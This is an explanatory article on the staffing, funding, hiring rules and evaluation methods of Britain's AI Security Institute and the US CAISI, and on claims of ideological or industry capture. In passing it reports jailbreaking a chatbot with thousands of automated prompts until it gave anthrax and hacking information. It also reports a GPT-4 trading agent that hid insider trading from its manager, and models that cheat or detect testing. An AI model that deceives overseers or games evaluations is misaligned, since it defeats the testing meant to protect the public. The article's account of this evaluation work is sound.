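# Scarce expertise or ideological capture: how government AI evaluation bodies are staffed

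## What the evaluation bodies do and why their staffing is disputed

Government AI evaluation bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed, including Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore. These bodies mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They rely mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

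Most of the people who can run a government's AI evaluations have worked either for AI companies, which have a financial stake in the results, or for research groups and nonprofits that think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In mid-2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute included Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, and two senior scientists who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of the AI company Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano, a researcher on catastrophic AI risk, as head of AI safety in the American body's first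 leadership team.

Critics take such lists as evidence that one intellectual movement controls a public body. Defenders say the people listed are among the few who could do the job. Neither side disputes the names, so settling the matter depends largely on what these people did in office and whom else a government could have hired.

### What happens in an evaluation

In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory that houses the US centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.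 Testers want to measure a model's knowledge as well as its refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a good deal of information about them.

To test for cyber risk, evaluators can give a model a long attack to carry out and see how far it gets. The British institute uses a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster. To test for biological and chemical risk, the US centre examines, among other things, how well models predict and design biological molecules. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* sought biosecurity experts and structural biologists, as well as software engineers, for this work.

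Other tests leave the safeguards on and try to break them. The New York Times described four of the British institute's experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute's attack team, or "red team", needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Results like these depend heavily on who is attacking. Failure to break a model is some evidence that its safeguards hold if the team is strong, but very little otherwise. A government therefore cannot staff these tests with generalists and trust a result that finds no weaknesses.

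Autonomy is the most contested area. The AI Security Institute studies whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves without permission, or evade attempts to control them. The American centre's written mandate is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds the assessment of foreign systems, including hidden backdoors. The sceptic's objection that loss of control over an AI system is a speculative worry that safety researchers brought with them is weaker now than it was in 2023. By October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing.

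The findings go first to the company, which can fix weaknesses before or after release. They also go to ministers, officials and security agencies, and some reach the public. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute released findings six days after the announcement, but it keeps much of its other research private.

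Neither body can compel companies to cooperate. The British institute has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches; if both accounts are right, companies share some things by choice and withhold others. Companies also choose whether to take part in the US centre's testing before release. The centre has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but that role gives it no authority of its own to block a release. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can request documents from model providers under the EU's AI Act, and fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover.

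Some British politicians want more than voluntary arrangements. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments through the institute insufficient, and the minister pointed to existing rules on AI at the point of use. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

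The lack of power affects the staffing dispute in two ways. A biased evaluator in London or Washington cannot ban a product, but can do harm through advice, publicity and the choice of what to test. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The two institutions and their names

The British body began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial budget of £100 million. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Its stated mission, quoted in IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The New York Times traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,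 three companies it would test.

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that it would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out. Leung became vice-chair in September. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

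In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, with experience at companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its policy and operations teams include people from Downing Street, the national security services and business. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million.

The American body has had far less money and a more difficult history. President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director the following February. Both Republicans and Democrats thought it important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Standards and Leadership* (2025), and it narrowly escaped large cuts early in President Trump's second term. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards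 and Innovation (CAISI), to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as the centre's director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

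ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The difference matters when comparing the two because a body with little money and no settled leadership has less to offer recruits and fewer ways to protect them.

### The safety community, effective altruism and longtermism

The safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams whose main concern is severe or catastrophic risk from AI. The community is informal, and its members disagree about a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had concluded by 2024 that human extinction is the default result of further AI development. Safety teams inside AI companies work on making the next model behave as intended, which assumes that development will continue.

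Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, and its early supporters gave mostly to global health charities. Some of them later decided that reducing the risk of a global catastrophe would do more good, and the movement became a large source of funding and people for AI safety. One argument for that change is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority because far more people may live in the future than are alive today.

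Effective altruism (EA), longtermism and concern about AI risk overlap, but a person can hold one without the others. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals. A researcher can worry about an AI-assisted pandemic because it would harm people alive today, without having any view about distant generations, and many people who worry about AI have never been involved in EA. An EA grant or a job at a safety nonprofit on someone's CV is therefore weak evidence of what they believe.

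The community's relations with AI companies range from partnership to open opposition. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with early money from investors who also funded safety research. In May 2023, company leaders and hundreds of professors signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. But parts of the community want those companies to stop building more powerful models.

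A former member of an AI company's safety team can therefore be suspected both of being too friendly to the company and of being too frightened of its products.

### Three charges that are often mixed

Capture here means the repeated steering of a public body away from the public interest and towards a particular group's aims, through that group's influence. A single odd decision does not meet this definition, nor does a decision that happens to please the group. Academic tests for capture also require more than a list of former employers. Hiring from a group gives it a possible channel of influence, but establishing capture also requires evidence that the group used the channel and that the public lost by it.

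Industry capture is capture by the companies the body is meant to examine. For example, an institute might find weak safeguards in a model but tone down its report for fear of losing early access to the next one. This could happen even if its staff had no opinion about human extinction and its minister preferred the harsher version. The voluntary agreements in both countries make this a real hazard whatever the evaluators believe.

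Ideological capture is control by a group united by beliefs rather than by commercial interest. An institute would be captured in this way if it drew nearly all its researchers from one network, and they kept spending most of the budget on runaway AI after their own results had shown fraud to be the greater danger and ministers had asked for work on it. No company would need to profit from this, and several might resent the extra scrutiny. It would count as capture because the researchers refused to follow the evidence and the public remit. A strong prior belief in some risk would not be enough, since that belief may turn out to be correct.

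Political control means that the government of the day directs a technical body's findings or staffing. CAISI is a possible example. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked them to allow as much of the research as possible to be published (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

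NIST still lists new work from the centre, including draft guidance open for comment until February 2027, so ABC News slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If the reported order was real, though, it could have been given without an ideological movement or a company behind it. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some critics fear that political direction will lead the centre to tone down findings to suit the industry, in which case political and industry influence would overlap. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and funds.

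Elected governments may set a public body's priorities, so some cases are easy to mistake for ideological capture. In 2025, British ministers publicly announced that the country's institute would concentrate on severe harms and not cover bias or free speech, citing national security and crime. A critic of the safety community would expect its members to choose roughly the same agenda. Anyone who calls this ideological capture has to show that the community's influence led ministers to choose the remit, and that the public was worse served as a result.

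## Why frontier-model testing skills were scarce, and who had them

When Britain and the United States set up their evaluation bodies in 2023, few people outside AI companies and the safety community had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. How much this limited whom the two governments could hire depends on what the work involves. The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, is a useful example because the British institute has explained in some detail how it built and ran the test.

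### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might do harm with an AI system and how. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers what the system can do, what kinds of attacker might use it, and what they would do with it. In The Last Ones, the attacker already has a foothold in a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected database. Writing that threat model takes someone who knows how real intruders behave, such as an intelligence analyst or a professional security tester. A test for biological weapons would need a biosecurity specialist. A test of whether a model could escape its developer's control needs someone who has thought hard about how that might happen, and in 2023 hardly anyone outside the safety community had.

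Task design turns the threat model into something a computer can run and score. Early cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server and finds a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade, but in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed their faults: players post solutions online, most challenges use only Linux, and every machine is usually visible to every other, whereas a real intruder has to explore, follow false leads and avoid monitoring. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many virtual machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps of one range, The Last Ones, fall into nine milestones, including stealing credentials and reverse engineering. Designing such a range is work for network engineers and people who have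 attacked networks for a living. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are rare partly because people with these skills are busy defending real systems.

Next, testers have to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give it tools, instructions and a program that lets it act over many steps, and sometimes train it further. They also limit how many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, it may use. In The Last Ones the limit is 100 million per attempt. A poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that tools and extra training can dramatically improve a model's results, and the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the commercial evaluator Irregular, found higher success rates when testers allowed more tokens. One developer's safety policy,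 quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accordingly treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation requires a machine-learning engineer with a lot of practice on the newest models.

Evaluators use a human baseline to interpret a model's score. For The Last Ones, the institute estimates that a skilled person would need 20 hours. When evaluators do measure people, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks them to state how many took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Uplift trials, which compare a group that has the model with a group that does not, are more demanding. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that their results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which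 tasks they get. Experimental psychologists and people who run clinical trials routinely deal with these problems.

The last step is interpreting the results. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished all 32 steps of a test range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. This was wise, because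 the institute later reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

Interpreting test results mostly takes skill in measurement. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the task to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. But interpretation also takes some knowledge of how models behave. Lawrence Chan, a former evaluator, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being tested (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A statistician who had never worked with a model might assume that its good behaviour in a test was typical.

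### Why companies held so much of the skill

Elicitation is hard to learn without a model to practise on. Before release, only the developer has the model and can prepare the version with reduced safeguards that testers usually want.

Outside testers also have little time. Ghanem said the institute turned to automated tests early on, partly because it often had only a short time before a release. In July 2026, some testers told Axios they now had days, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits.

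Testing also requires expensive computing. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can consume a billion tokens for one model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a tester who cannot afford more tokens does not know where its performance would level off. A company's staff can repeat such experiments on the company's machines months before release, while a university group in 2023 mostly paid to use models already on the market. People therefore gained much of the skill by working at two or three firms.

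### The first testers and their funders

OpenAI and Anthropic both went outside the safety community when they needed expertise on weapons. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it in March 2023. More than 50 outside specialists helped test it, from fields that included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. In 2023, Anthropic's staff spent over 150 hours with biosecurity experts, testing what information its models could provide.

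OpenAI turned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving the company, to test whether a model could act on its own. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation team, ARC Evals. The team checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather money and computing power, and found it ineffective at this. In an account that METR later quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not train the model further and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems.

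ARC Evals became an independent organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) at the end of 2023. METR has since said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations carried out under non-disclosure agreements. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, and by the time governments started hiring, the best-known outside team had perhaps a year's head start and experience from only a few pilots.

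Redwood Research and Apollo Research were two other early nonprofits. Redwood, founded in Berkeley in 2021, did technical safety research and later worked on "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its safeguards. Apollo started in London in 2023 to study deception by models. At the Bletchley summit that November, it presented a simulated trading agent, built on GPT-4, that traded on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager.

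Philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk paid for most of this work. Open Philanthropy, which is aligned with effective altruism, gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and gave Apollo a start-up grant of about $1.5 million. METR does not take payment from companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In 2024 it raised $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from a wider set of donors. Bak-Coleman, a critic of these groups, writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of them belong to an ecosystem that grew "on a wave of effective altruism money".

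That seems right, and there is an innocent explanation, which is that almost nobody else was paying for this work. Governments had not yet begun to test models, and companies had little reason to finance outsiders who might embarrass them. But funders also choose which questions get studied. These funders cared about autonomy and deception, so the first independent testers learned to test for them.

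### How many people, and at what price

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed count of the wider AI safety field, estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. If the technical field grew steadily between those dates, it had 350 to 400 people when the institutes began to hire.

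These figures are rough. The analyst listed 70 organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each. He listed one organisation twice by mistake. The company numbers look especially low. The list counted 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought there were more than 40, and another commenter asked why the analysis left out other frontier companies. Another reader noticed that each new edition raised the estimates for earlier years, and calculated that the true total for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than the latest estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people.

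Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

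Neither count separates evaluators from other safety researchers, many of whom study the inner workings of models and have never run a dangerous-capability test. Even if the true numbers were double those published, a government looking for experienced testers in 2023 would have found few enough to fit in a lecture hall.

Few of them would have been cheap to hire. In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000 a year. By March 2026 METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertised $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. Companies pay even more, and The New York Times reported that many staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. The ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $191,900 in 2024. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a range of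 £65,000 to £145,000, or about $195,000 at the top. Nearly half of that top salary is a technical allowance, which the institute can pay because the post is outside the usual civil service pay framework. The advert also offers early access to several unreleased models with plenty of computing power, which most employers cannot provide.

Pay explains only part of the shortage. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, relayed a Business Insider interview in which Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people. It had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000. The field itself is responsible for some of the shortage. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise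 juniors, and so hired very selectively and turned promising candidates away. MATS has an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with METR's difficulty in hiring.

Low government pay also affects who applies. An engineer who gives up most of a company salary needs a reason, and the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe is a strong one. A good engineer without that belief could do the same work but would be less likely to take the job.

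### Scarcity as a matter of definition

A government that advertises for people who have tested frontier models for catastrophic risk rules out most of the world's testers. Many people had parts of the skill. NIST had tested companies' face-recognition software since 2000 on images the companies never saw, and in 2019 it compared the error rates of 189 algorithms across demographic groups. Security firms broke into networks under contract. Staff at biosecurity laboratories knew which steps in making a pathogen are difficult. Social scientists ran controlled trials, and algorithm auditors had exposed flaws in commercial systems without the companies' help.

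Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) argued that civil society and historically affected communities should help develop better AI safety methods. It cited a letter in which the House Science Committee had called the existing methods contested and lacking in scientific validity. If the methods are unsettled, experience in using them is a weaker qualification than it appears.

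The objection holds easily for the threat model in The Last Ones. Britain's intelligence and cybersecurity agencies knew more about network intruders than any AI nonprofit did, and the institute recruited from them. There is also direct evidence that the objection holds for task design. The institute credits SpecterOps, a security firm, with designing and building its ranges, in a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The government bought that skill from outside the safety community.

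The objection is weakest for elicitation. A security tester can watch a model and tell it when it is on the wrong track, and the institute uses experts in this way. But somebody has to build the agent, notice when a failure came from the set-up rather than the model, and know what to try next. In 2023 the people who knew how to do this were mostly at companies and their nonprofit partners. The shortage was as much of access and time as of talent, because the knowledge was very new and a capable machine-learning engineer from a bank or a university could probably have picked it up within months, given the models to practise on.

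For the human baseline, social scientists were better qualified than most safety researchers. Ghanem said in his talk that his team had cut back on randomised trials of phishing and fraud, both because it thought the evidence on those risks was already good and because of the "skills and shape of our team". The first reason is sound, but the second means that existing staff had some influence on which risks the government measured.

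For interpretation, NIST's measurement scientists had the right training and lacked only familiarity with the models' odder habits, which colleagues could supply.

Algorithm auditors hardly appear in this test, which points to a deeper form of the objection. They would have had little to do on The Last Ones, but they would have been central to evaluating whether a model treats people unfairly, which the British institute's remit now excludes. A government chooses which risk to study before it chooses experts, so it will find most of the expertise in the safety community if it has decided to study loss of control, but elsewhere if it has decided to study discrimination.

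On this evidence, skills in elicitation and in threat modelling for autonomous AI were scarce, and few people could direct a whole evaluation. That scarcity would justify putting people with these skills in charge of technical teams in 2023, but not filling every post from the same network, because security testers, biologists and trial designers were available for much of the other work.

### The pool in 2026

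The market has since grown. Irregular and EquiStamp sell evaluations, and SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made attack scenarios for testing AI. But hard tests have become expensive to build. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders.

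National laboratories have also begun testing models. Los Alamos started working with OpenAI in 2024 to study how much models can help people with laboratory biology. Cambridge University's Kinds of Intelligence group mainly builds technical evaluations and benchmarks. New methods may also make testing less dependent on a company's trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, tested Google's Gemini inside a secure computing environment. Google could not read the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AVERI alone graded the answers, but it gave its report to Google in confidence and published no safety score.

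AI agents now do some of the work. The British institute has used automatic graders to review hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task and summarise where the model got stuck, which no human team could do in the time available. This has not made recruitment easier. People interviewed by MATS Research thought that automation was raising the standard for human researchers, because the remaining work needs the most judgement.

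Demand for people who can test frontier models has grown faster than supply. Illinois passed a law on AI audits in July 2026, and a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there are too few qualified people for a regime that strict. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

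Companies still control access, too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that they would get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

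Some of the newer organisations draw on the same people as the older ones. The AI Evaluator Forum, which campaigns for independent testing, consists of twelve research groups. Bak-Coleman points out that the same names often recur in this field. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of a third, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown research centre and at Longview Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. A government that hired one person from each of several such groups could still end up with people who had worked together before.

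## How the institutes recruited

British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The AI Safety Institute hired many of its technical staff under an exception to that rule. NIST could also bypass ordinary federal hiring rules, but it had far less money and, from early 2025, worked under an administration that was cutting its staff. These rules matter to the dispute about capture because they affect how much outsiders can learn about a hiring decision and how long the new hire is likely to stay.

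### The British route

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments on their own authority, and the Commission audits them later. However, it must approve exceptions in advance for posts at or above director level, the second pay band of the senior civil service. This threshold applies to salary as well as rank, so an engineer who manages nobody can need approval because of pay alone.

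That was awkward for an institute that wanted to hire well-paid engineers quickly. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that people in this field expected to start work about a week after applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the department argued in its business case that the team had an urgent goal and that the necessary skills did not exist across government. That argument covers only existing civil servants and leaves open whether security firms, universities or national laboratories could have supplied people with those skills.

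The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". A single class approval covers several exceptional appointments of a certain kind, and a department can get it before choosing the candidates. The Commission's conditions for the institute covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The department must also report its appointees regularly, and the Commission publishes most of the names every six months. The pilot started with a few posts. The Commission raised the number as the institute's reporting improved, and has since extended the scheme to other organisations.

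The conditions the Commission has described are meant to ensure that the institute tests for competence. They do not cover where candidates used to work, who paid for that work, or how many recruits come from the same place, so a department could meet all of them and still hire an entire team from one nonprofit.

The exception did not stop the AI Safety Institute from advertising jobs publicly. In 2024 it listed a post at £105,000 to £135,000 on public job sites, under the label "Temporary (not fair and open)". According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and then have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Xander Davies,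 who led the red team in May 2026, was a 25-year-old American who had studied at Harvard. Security vetting narrows the pool for some posts, because the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest level usually requires ten.

The institute pays these recruits a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". One advert, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, lists £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. Lower down, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert offers £85,000 to £95,000, including a base of £42,495. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At the top level, that contribution is worth about £19,900 a year, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the whole salary.

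The £145,000 ceiling applies to everyone below the senior leadership. In its *Research Director* advert, the AI Security Institute said it would consider paying more for that post. It asked for a commitment of at least 12 months and said a secondment was possible, in which the recruit's usual employer lends them to the government.

Most terms are short. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people who joined the institute, all on temporary 24-month appointments, including a head of testing, a head of alignment (the study of how to make AI behave as intended) and several software engineers. Some staff described their time there to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". A two-year term makes it easier to attract people who do not want to abandon a career in industry. But evaluators may then be looking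 for their next job while testing the products of the companies most likely to hire them.

Recruits also select themselves. The institute advertises for "mission-first owners" on its careers page, and in *Why I joined AISI* its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, encouraged other technical people to follow him into government. When he announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". These recruiting appeals may add to the deterrent effect of low pay on engineers who think the catastrophic risks are exaggerated, and no interview procedure can correct for that.

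Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. Their evidence is the Commission's own account of a scheme it helped design. The institute's test results, which security experts have cited widely, are better evidence that its hires could do the work.

### The American routes

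NIST's strongest hiring power dates from 2022, before the AI Safety Institute existed. A provision in the U.S. Code, *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024), exempts the commerce secretary from the usual rules on appointing, grading and paying scientists and engineers. Their basic pay can reach the vice president's salary, about $285,000 in 2024. But the power covers only 15 people across NIST, as many as the British institute reported in a single six-month list. It expires in August 2027, though a Senate bill would extend it to 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

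Direct hire is a less generous power but has no such cap. Around the start of 2024, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, authorised it for certain AI jobs across the government, and also authorised some temporary appointments (Government Executive, 2024). Under direct hire, according to NIST's *Section 8*, applicants must still meet the qualifications and pass any required assessment, but NIST does not rank them against each other or give preference to military veterans. Qualified applicants can go straight to the hiring official, who has wide discretion.

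CAISI, the American centre, used direct hire to recruit technical staff for its Frontier Assessment team. The job notice listed two grades. The lower required a year's experience that demonstrated an understanding of machine learning or software engineering and included some technical AI research or software building. The higher required experience of leading technical teams. Neither required experience of testing frontier models, and a degree did not count towards the qualifications. An engineer from a bank could have met these requirements, so on paper the candidate pool extends far beyond the safety community. It is harder to find out whom CAISI chose from that pool.

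The notice also allowed the appointment to be extended to four years without another competition. New staff had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and again every year. These disclosures can reveal shares in an AI company but not beliefs about AI. New staff might also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they would lose the job unless they received written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". This requirement gives the government of the day a way to remove people it dislikes, whatever their technical record.

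Recruits had reason to take such conditions seriously. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST in March 2025. Of these, 42 had joined under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that also created the 15-person hiring power. The article does not give a separate number for the AI institute.

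Federal agencies can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, state governments and some nonprofits can lend them employees for up to two years at first, and the two employers can share the cost. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this "governing by assignment" and describe it as an important response to the shortage of experts in government. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the act, so an AI evaluation body can borrow more easily from a university or a safety nonprofit than from OpenAI. It is unclear how many people the American centre has borrowed under the act.

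By 2026, CAISI was also seeking guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits, and it had offices in San Francisco and Washington (Smith 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The San Francisco office meant CAISI could recruit engineers who did not want to leave the city, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The research consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024, gave the institute access to a much wider range of people than it could employ. It had more than 200 members, including the main AI developers, universities and civil-society groups. Members kept paying their own employees, who contributed to NIST's work on guidelines and measurement. The arrangement also let companies help shape guidelines for testing their own products, a risk of industry capture that checking the backgrounds of NIST's own staff would not detect.

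### Who was hired

The known leaders of the two bodies came from a mixture of AI companies, universities and government.

| Body | Leader | Post | Previous employer or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ian Hogarth | Chair, from 2023 | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | Founding director, 2023–2025 | Prime minister's private office |
| UK | Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | OpenAI |
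| UK | Yarin Gal | Research director, now former | University of Oxford |
| UK | Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, 2024–2026 | Google DeepMind, and earlier OpenAI |
| UK | Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford and Google DeepMind |
| UK | Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–2026 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | Director, from August 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and earlier Downing Street |
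| UK | Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, from August 2026 | Civil service |
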